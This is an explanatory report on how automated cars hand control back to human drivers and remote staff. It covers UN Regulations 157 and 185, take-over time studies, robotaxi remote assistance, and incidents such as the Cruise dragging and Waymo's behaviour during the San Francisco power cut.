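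The rule for unplanned events can't guarantee that much, because the car may detect the event too late. One of the regulation's examples is a load falling from a truck. If the load lands 60 metres ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, the car will reach it in 1.7 seconds, and a driver reading a magazine will hardly have looked up. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to carry out a separate emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, with full braking if necessary, whether or not it has also called the driver.

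### From the first warning to a standstill

A transition demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car also switches off any film or game on its own screens, but it can't stop the driver from looking at a magazine or a handheld phone. Within 4 seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt.

Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts its fallback, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand.

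The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop in the safest place it can reach. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, so it may be able to reach the hard shoulder. If it can't change lanes safely, it stops in its own lane. The system then switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until she restarts the engine.

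To find how much road this takes, let *v* be the speed in metres per second, *t* the waiting time and *a* the braking rate. The total distance is:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes, so it needs at least 524 metres to stop if it holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
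|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

(Rounding explains the odd metre at 60 km/h.)

For a planned exit, the car has to alert the driver more than half a kilometre ahead. With gentler braking, at 2 metres per second squared, the braking distance doubles to 326 metres and the total rises to 687 metres. The car can reduce these distances by slowing down while it waits for the driver.

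An unplanned event may leave much less time. If the car first detects a closed lane 250 metres ahead, it will reach the cones in 7 seconds at 130 km/h, before the 10 seconds are up. It therefore can't hold its speed while it waits for the driver to take over. It can stop in that distance by braking at about 2.6 metres per second squared, provided that it starts at once, and the regulation requires it to stop for a blocked lane even while it is still waiting for her.

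After a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, failed brakes or a loss of power, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of giving the driver 10 seconds. It may no longer be able to do everything the regulation requires, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. The driver's help may be most valuable in these cases, though she could have the least time to give it.

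### How the car checks that a driver is available

A driver who has fainted or climbed into the back seat can't respond to a transition demand, so the car monitors her throughout the journey. It has to detect whether she is in her seat, has fastened her belt and is available to take over.

To treat the driver as available, the car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Otherwise, it must warn her immediately. If she doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds of the warning starting, the car must issue a transition demand.

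Under these limits, a car could meet the minimum requirements and still take over a minute to stop after its driver faints. Suppose she faints just after the car has confirmed both signs, and the car uses all the time it is allowed. It takes 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warns her for 15 and waits another 10 before it starts to brake. At 130 km/h it covers almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds, then brakes for 9 seconds more. A good camera would detect her closed eyes much sooner, and the regulation lets the car treat her as unavailable at any time.

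The regulation's rules on system safety and driver monitoring set no limit in hours, and its definition of an automated lane keeping system refers only to "extended periods" without further driver input. The car may drive all night as long as the driver shows signs of being available and the conditions hold. The important limit is the 30-second one, which applies to the driver rather than the car and serves the same purpose as a train's vigilance device. The car checks its own equipment continuously without relying on the driver.

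Being available is a much lower standard than being ready. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in her seat, so she passes the availability test even if she hasn't noticed that it has started to snow. This is consistent with level 3, which lets her look away, but it means that every handover starts with no measure of how much she has to catch up on.

### How the driver gets the car back

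A driver should not end up in charge of the car by merely brushing the wheel, so during a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if her eyes or head are directed mainly at the road or the driving task, or if her eyes are on the mirrors.

The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. To override it by steering, the driver must exceed a threshold of force and duration, which varies with signs of the driver's attention. A driver who jerks the wheel while waking up may therefore need to turn it harder than one who is watching the road. The car may weaken or suppress an input that it predicts will cause an immediate collision.

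| Step | What the car can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether her eyes or head move after the warning | Whether she knows what the warning means |
| Look up | Where her eyes or head are pointing | Whether she has seen the lorry |
| Understand | Nothing directly | Whether she knows why the car called her |
| Decide | Nothing directly | What she intends to do |
| Act | Whether she holds the wheel, steers or brakes | Whether the action suits the situation |

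The table shows why the attention check is necessary but insufficient. The car can observe the steps before and after understanding, but a camera can't measure understanding itself, because a driver can look straight at a road sign and still be thinking about her magazine.

The regulation is also meant to prevent confusion about who is driving. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically start another function that continuously steers or controls speed. If it did, the driver might feel the wheel moving and think the car was still driving. The car may gradually reduce its steering support to help the driver adjust, and emergency braking stays on.

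### What take-over experiments found

Researchers have mostly studied handovers in driving simulators, where they can surprise a driver without putting anyone in danger. The results vary greatly because the experiments differ in how urgent the situation is, what the driver is doing beforehand and when researchers stop timing the response.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, gave distracted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane and compared them with people who were already driving manually. Drivers with 5 seconds' warning decided sooner than those with 7, but generally responded worse. A short warning can therefore speed up a take-over by making drivers skip checks they should make, such as looking in the mirror before changing lanes.

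In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when the car prompted them, with no obstacle ahead and no deadline. When the drivers had been watching the road, the median time was about 4.6 seconds, and times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. When they had been reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds, and times ranged from about 3 to 21 seconds.

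The slowest time in that study was more than twice the 10 seconds after which a car may begin to stop. The driver may have been able to take over sooner, but nobody had told her to hurry, and people who have time often use it to check the mirrors or finish a sentence. The study is better evidence of how drivers behave at a motorway exit than of how they behave when a lane is closing. It is the more useful of the two experiments for planned handovers, which may well be the most common kind.

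The broadest survey is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. Mean take-over times in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds and averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a take-over in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the warning. They were slower if they had been looking at something else or holding a device.

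The average of 2.7 seconds is well under ten seconds, but it covers many urgent situations and people who knew they were in an experiment. A car owner who has had no transition demand for three months is in a different position from a volunteer who had one ten minutes ago. The team also found that times varied more in experiments with longer averages, so conditions that slow a typical driver tend to delay the slowest drivers even more. The effect of holding a device is a particular concern because the regulation's automatic switch-off applies only to the car's own screens.

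Drivers may also need time to drive well after they take back control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steady their steering. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. A study that measured only how long drivers took to touch the wheel would count most of them as successful. Unsteady steering may do no harm on an empty road, but it is a problem for a driver who has to weave through roadworks right after the handover.

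The length of the automated drive may matter too. *Long Automated Driving Phase Affects Take-Over Performance* (Bourrelly et al., 2019) compared take-overs after about ten minutes of automated driving with take-overs after an hour. After the longer drive, people reacted about half a second later and swerved more sharply. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in half a second. That delay is a small part of a 10-second allowance, but it could determine whether the car hits a nearby obstacle. One simulator experiment can't establish a maximum number of hours for automated driving, but it gives makers a reason to test handovers at the end of a long drive as well as at the start. The driver checks in Regulation 157 don't replace such tests, because they measure only whether the driver is available.

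### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to look up and take the wheel, but some may need longer, and those who have taken over may not yet be driving normally.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 98 per cent of drivers take over within 10 seconds. Out of 1,000 transition demands, the car will have to handle 20 by itself. If a model's owners receive 5,000 demands a day between them, their cars will make 100 unplanned stops a day, some of them in a traffic lane. An average take-over time doesn't show what the real figures are, because two groups of drivers with the same average can have very different numbers of slow responders.

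The car's behaviour while it waits for the driver matters more than the number of seconds it waits. A driver who needs 12 seconds to respond causes only an awkward stop if the car keeps a safe distance, brakes for obstacles and can reach the hard shoulder, but may cause a crash if the car can only hold its lane. The 10-second rule is acceptable as the earliest moment for a routine fallback, provided the car keeps driving safely after that time, as Regulation 157 requires.

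A longer wait is not always safer. Waiting 15 seconds instead of 10 would give slow drivers more time, but it would also take the car another 181 metres towards whatever it couldn't handle. If the driver is unconscious, the longer wait doesn't help. Gold and colleagues' finding also suggests that some drivers would take longer to respond if they had more time.

For planned events, the warning could come much earlier. The exit is already known when the driver switches the system on, so the car need not wait until the last 524 metres to call her. With 30 seconds' warning at 130 km/h, it would call her about 1,250 metres before the exit and could still stop in time. That is long enough for every take-over in Eriksson and Stanton's study, with at least 4 seconds to spare, but it does not leave the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers may need to settle their steering. The car should therefore also avoid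 handing over just before a sharp bend or a busy junction.

A driver may acknowledge an early warning and then go back to her magazine. A maker can reduce this risk by sending two separate messages. The first is a quiet notice, two minutes before the exit, to finish what she is doing. The second is the transition demand, with its escalating warnings and 10-second deadline. The early notice also gives her time to put on her glasses, pick up a dropped phone or move her seat forward, which she should not have to do during those 10 seconds.

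The maker has fewer options for unplanned events. It has to make the car detect trouble earlier, slow the car down when visibility is poor, or prove that the car can handle the event without the driver. If rain halves the range of the car's sensors, slowing down will usually help more than sounding a louder alarm. A 10-second handover followed by a full stop takes 173 fewer metres at 95 km/h than at 130 km/h.

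A fleet buyer can ask the carmaker for more than the average take-over time. The useful figures are the times for the slowest 1 or 2 per cent of take-overs, the share of take-over demands that end with the car stopping itself, and how steadily people drive in the first 40 seconds after taking over. These figures should come from drivers who were busy with ordinary things, such as using a phone or eating, and who had not recently practised taking over. Bainbridge's point that skill fades without use applies to drivers too, so results from professional test drivers would be too optimistic.

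### What Regulation 185 asks of the fallback user

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted a broader set of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 covers cars whether or not they need a driver in reserve. Its scope begins at level 3, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

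The regulation is not yet in force and can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the text a draft. The countries that belong to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of roughly a month after the vote.

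It relies less than Regulation 157 on fixed tests with a pass mark, and requires the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. The maker also has to run a safety management system and report on how its cars perform on the road. This should suit handovers, because the right amount of time depends on the speed, the road and what the car can do alone. It also gives more responsibility to the assessor, who has to judge whether the maker's evidence includes enough drivers who are slow to take over.

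The regulation separates features that need a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary of the parallel global rules, explains that features that need a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. Both requirements resemble those in Regulation 157 but apply to a much wider range of vehicles and roads.

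Some governments already want the handover rules to be clearer. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, submitted a group of changes that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises:

- An advance notice that the fallback user should prepare would not count as the start of the handover.
- The car would suspend films and similar activities on its own equipment as soon as the handover began.
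- It would give up control gradually as the person took over, and could increase its control again if the vehicle's response became unsafe.
- If the person was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, it would have to end the handover and carry out its fallback.
- To count as suitably engaged, a person would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. Their gaze could move between several relevant areas instead of staying on one.

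The first proposal would allow the early, quiet notice that planned events need without starting the countdown too soon. The last proposal comes closest to testing whether the driver understands the situation. A driver who checks the road and the mirror, then slows down for the cones, gives better evidence of understanding than one who stares ahead with both hands on the wheel. However, it would also drop the current requirement to touch the wheel, so its value depends on how strictly makers define an appropriate response.

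Letting the car take control back is harder to judge. It could save a driver who grabs the wheel in a panic and swerves towards the barrier. But a driver might also swerve to avoid a plank that the sensors missed, and the car would then steer her back towards it. The maker would have to show that the car intervenes wrongly much less often than drivers do. Because the car would be overseeing the driver, the errors it corrects should be compared with the errors it adds, as they are for a human overseer.

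Draft guidance from April 2026 would also let a car with a fallback user hand over control when a police officer or another road safety agent gives it instructions. This makes sense if the officer is waving traffic through a gap in the barrier and the car has already slowed to walking pace, because even a driver who takes 20 seconds to put her book away would at worst cause a short queue.

### Level 3 cars on the market

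Carmakers have been cautious with level 3. In March 2021 Honda began leasing out 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a level 3 system for slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot received the first approval under Regulation 157 that December and worked at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h in Germany, and BMW began to offer a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. In December 2025 China approved its first two level 3 models for limited routes, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox at up to 80 km/h.

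These speeds are all well below the 130 km/h that Regulation 157 permits. The handover is far easier in a traffic jam, because a car at 60 km/h can wait 10 seconds for the driver and then stop, all within 201 metres, and the vehicles behind it are already moving slowly. But a driver gains less from a system that lets her read only in a jam, on certain roads and in good weather. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being, because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build.

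The commercial problem with level 3 cars comes partly from the handover. A level 3 car needs sensors and backup equipment good enough to drive without supervision, but it still needs a person ready to take over. The buyer pays for most of the equipment of a driverless car but can't sleep or sit in the back. A maker may reasonably decide to sell a cheaper level 2 system, or to wait until the car can handle every situation in its operating envelope alone.

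### Why level 2 needs constant supervision

Many more cars have level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, but they must keep watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also requires the driver to supervise, which is why Tesla includes the word "Supervised" in its name.

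Level 2 and level 3 can feel almost identical from the driver's seat, because in both the car steers itself and keeps its distance from the one in front. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two categories. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists Regulation 157 among the rules for driver assistance, although the regulation's introduction calls it the first regulatory step for an automated driving system. Level 2 driver assistance in the European Union comes under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

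When something goes wrong, a level 3 car has to detect that it needs help, alert the driver and keep driving while she responds. A level 2 car may do none of these. If it misreads a faded lane marking and drifts sideways at half a metre a second towards a barrier one metre away, the driver has 2 seconds to notice and correct it, perhaps without any warning. A driver who was watching the road can do that, but one who was reading and needed 6 seconds to take over would hit the barrier.

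Level 2 can still make driving safer. Bocharov (2021) argues in a set of slides that continuous assistance may encourage people to keep a proper distance and stay within the speed limit. He lists speeding and tailgating among the main contributors to accidents, but he also lists disengagement from the driving task. A system that rarely needs correcting makes it easier to disengage. The vigilance experiments found that people are poor at watching for rare faults, so a hands-free car needs a camera that checks where the driver is looking.

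In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, says drivers should understand the difference between systems that help them drive and systems that drive for them. It warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise, and objects to making the user responsible while an automated system is driving.

In the specification for a level 3 car, a fleet manager can allow the driver to read on the motorway, provided he stays in his seat with his belt fastened and puts the book down at the first warning. For a level 2 car, she must set the unattended period to zero, because someone must always be watching.

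## Running driverless cars with remote staff

Nobody sits at the wheel of a robotaxi, so it can't hand over the controls at speed as a level 3 car does. Instead, it usually keeps control and hands over a single decision, asking a person in a distant office for advice or permission. If it has to, it reaches a safe state by itself. The person may have been helping a different car ten seconds earlier. Some of the staff who help Waymo's cars work 8,500 miles away in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

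This arrangement avoids the hurried take-over of a level 3 car, but only if the car can stay safe while it waits for a reply. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request.

### Assistance, driving and a visit to the car

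In remote assistance, a remote worker gives the car advice or permission while the car keeps control. In remote driving, the worker steers the car. If neither works, somebody has to go to the car.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | A visit to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the car | The car | The distant person | The person who arrives |
| Effect of a slow connection | The car waits longer for an answer | The driver steers by an old picture | None once the person is there |
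| Suitable problem | Confusing cones at roadworks | A car that can't find its own way out of a lane | A flat battery or a damaged wheel |

A delay matters much more in remote driving. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels more than 3 metres in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver with that much delay sees where the car used to be. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

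Most of the seven companies say their remote staff cannot drive the cars, but Tesla's can as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They can then move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. He has a point, because advice can determine what a car does even if the adviser never steers it. For a specification, the useful distinction is whether the person or the car has to prevent a collision while the car is moving, and in remote assistance it is always the car.

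Motional sends field staff when its remote team can't solve a problem. In an emergency, the first person to reach the car may be a firefighter. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker, and may finally move the car themselves, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). These steps leave them less time to fight the fire.

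### The course of one request

Suppose a Waymo car comes to roadworks where the cones seem to close both lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares what follows to phoning a friend. Together with the company's letter to Markey, it gives this sequence:

1. The car sends a request for more information. It may do so even if it could confidently carry on.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question.
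3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem and usually solves it before the answer arrives.
4. If it still needs the answer, the car checks it against what its sensors show. It can follow the suggestion, delay it or reject it.
5. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

In one of Waymo's videos, a remote agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the road.

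Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. The extra tenth of a second, which Markey's office objects to, is a small part of an exchange that lasts several seconds. The office's objection about training deserves more weight. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, although Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

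The car can reject a remote agent's answer if the proposed path has a cyclist in it, but a car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Because a person can make the wrong decision after a hand-back, a buyer should test how often agents answer correctly, using recordings of real scenes, and count their errors alongside the car's own.

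### What operators disclose

The replies to Markey give some idea of working conditions and connection speeds.

| Company | One-way delay | Remote driving | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No | Not disclosed |
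| Nuro | 200 ms | No | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No | Not disclosed |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called its intervention rate a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by that number, since a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one. But a city still needs to know how much the cars rely on agents' answers to judge how a fleet will cope with an emergency.

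The published figures allow a rough upper limit on how often remote agents can answer cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, although not every car is on the road at once. Together the cars drive roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took a minute and all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could give 4,200 answers an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles. The figures don't show whether the actual rate is close to this limit or a hundred times lower.

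Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, disclosed more. In November 2023 it told the broadcaster CNBC that its cars sent a request for help about every four to five miles, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive said that staff were assisting cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, a fleet of 1,000 cars would keep 30 people busy on average, while Cruise's ratio would provide 50 to 67. That is enough for ordinary busy periods, but not for requests from most of the fleet at once.

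How often a car stands still because it needs help might be a more useful measure than the number of requests. The CPUC, the California commission that licenses passenger services, has described a "stoppage event" as a driverless car not moving when it should be. It later set a threshold of 120 seconds for cars that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop can tell whether the car needed help, but a car stopped in a traffic lane for two minutes affects other people whatever the cause.

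### How many people a fleet needs

To find how many staff are busy on average, an operator multiplies the number of cars by the requests each makes per hour and by the minutes each request takes, then divides by 60. If 1,000 cars each ask once in two hours and a request takes one minute, the result is:

1,000 × 0.5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 8.3

An average of 8.3 people are busy at any moment, but 8 would not be enough because more requests arrive at some times than at others. If requests from different cars arrive independently, the number of people needed follows a Poisson distribution, and more than 15 would be needed only about 1 per cent of the time. A manager could reasonably put 15 people on duty and expect very short waits.

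A power cut breaks the assumption that the cars ask independently. If it makes all 1,000 cars ask within ten minutes, they create 1,000 minutes of work, and the operator needs 100 people to keep up. The 15 on duty can answer only 150 cars in that time, which leaves 850 waiting. They need 67 minutes to answer everyone, and the last car to ask waits almost an hour. The surge would hardly change the monthly average number of requests.

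The queue could also refill, because a car cleared to cross one dark junction may soon reach another. If each of the 1,000 cars asked for permission at a new junction every three minutes, the work would need 333 people until the lights came back on. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can look after, is not useful here because it assumes the machines need attention at different times.

Hiring 333 people to sit idle until the next power cut would be absurd. The operator has better options:

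- If the cars can settle nine in ten of these questions themselves, 1,000 requests become 100, and 10 people can handle them within the ten minutes.
- One person can mark a whole district as having no power, which answers the same question for every car there.
- The operator can take cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

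All three depend on detecting the surge early. The operator therefore needs a hand-back event for the fleet as well as for each car, such as 20 cars sending requests for help with dark traffic signals within two minutes. A manager should receive that alert, because the agents are busy with individual cars and may not notice the pattern.

### Cruise and the decision to move after a crash

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

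Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It therefore tried to leave the traffic lane, which is often sensible after a minor collision, but it didn't recognise that a person was under it.

Remote assistants usually take a few seconds to answer a request, which would have been too slow to prevent the dragging. At the top speed it reached, the car would cover 20 feet in under two seconds. It needed a rule to stay still after a possible collision with a person until somebody confirmed that it could move. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded to crashes. General Motors stopped funding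 the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The case shows that a fallback can be more dangerous than doing nothing. Pulling over clears the road, but to do it safely the car must detect what is around and beneath it, and a crash may damage the sensors it needs for that. Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. A buyer considering such a design should ask how the car makes sure nobody is underneath before it moves.

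### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation on 20 December 2025 cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

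Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California commission. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking cars or recalling them to depots faster.

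Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when people retrieved the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. They seem to have counted each stop as a separate car, although one car can stop several times. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

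These numbers don't measure the harm the stops caused. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is far too low because staff were dealing with the emergency rather than filling in reports.

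Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers did not help cars that were already stuck. The backlog that began at about 5 p.m. can't explain an earlier incident, in which a Waymo blocked firefighters arriving at the substation shortly after 2.18 p.m.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for help. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had had similar trouble six months earlier, on 8 June, when they made five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to send a text message. An operator that plans extra staff to handle its cars' requests should also plan extra staff for the hotline, because the same event overloads both.

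According to the filing, the cars wait at these junctions until an agent has dealt with their request, whereas in Waymo's usual account of remote assistance the car carries on with or without an answer. The agent's answer therefore acts as permission, and any system that waits for permission needs a time limit and a fallback. Before entering a dark junction, for example, a car might wait 30 seconds for an answer and then turn away or park. Staying at the junction is a poor fallback because the car blocks the people trying to deal with the emergency.

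The order in which remote staff answer cars' requests for help can also matter. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so some might have to move before others could. An agent who helps the car at the back of a line can't get it moving until someone helps the car at the front. Staff need to see the whole street and be able to help a car that is blocking an ambulance first.

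Since then Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as having no power so that fewer cars send requests. These changes address the cause of the surge, which is better than only adding staff. But at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of staff to cars was, or when it would have more capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) had reported in January that the company was similarly unwilling to share information, though it later released the number of stops. Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether the new arrangements could handle a larger power cut.

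Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of operators controlling unmanned aircraft, called for rules on how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Failures later in 2026

By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, and the cars still met situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Several of that year's failures involved where a car stopped or how long it could stay there.

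In March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In July, idling Waymos ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A battery reserve based only on the distance to the depot isn't enough in a traffic jam, because a waiting car still uses power. If its computers and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, a reserve of 9 kilowatt-hours lasts three hours and leaves nothing for the drive back. The car has to call for help or leave the busy area while it can still move.

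In November a Waymo stopped on tram tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that its two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt. A specification that requires the car to "stop safely" should list places where it must never stop, including tracks, junctions and the exits of fire stations.

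Floods show how hard it is to set the threshold for stopping. In May Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and it later paused service in Atlanta when another did the same. In November its cars blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco, apparently because they couldn't or wouldn't drive through the water, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The company paused service until the weather improved. That was probably right, because remote staff can't easily judge the water's depth from a camera picture. Heavy rain also affects many cars at once, so it is better to treat it as a limit on when the cars may operate than to have each car request help.

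Other cars failed to respond properly to people directing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars entered roadworks and one tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police weave across the lanes to slow everyone down. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* a further recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people control the traffic by hand. If a car classifies a weaving police car as an ordinary slow vehicle with high confidence, it may not send a request to remote staff. The makers therefore have to define "police are controlling the traffic" as a separate event and test whether the car detects it.

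### Rules in Germany, the United Kingdom and California

Lawmakers have approached remote supervision in different ways. Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 and added a detailed ordinance in 2022. The United Kingdom passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and plans to issue permits for pilot services from spring 2026 and put the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. California regulates through state laws such as AB 1777 and two agencies, the DMV and the commission that licenses passenger services.

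| | Germany | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for remote supervision | A qualified "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres | A licensed operator, for journeys with no user in charge | The company with the permit, which must train its remote staff |
| Whether a person must watch constantly | No | No. A car doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody monitors it in order to intervene at once | No, but a link must show staff the vehicle's location and status |
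| Times set by the rules | A check before each day's service and a full inspection every 90 days | Left largely to later regulations | First responders must be able to reach a person by telephone within 30 seconds |

The German rules describe most fully how control returns to remote staff. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state and can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. It must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must reach the minimal-risk state by itself if the radio link fails. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025 for a five-year trial.

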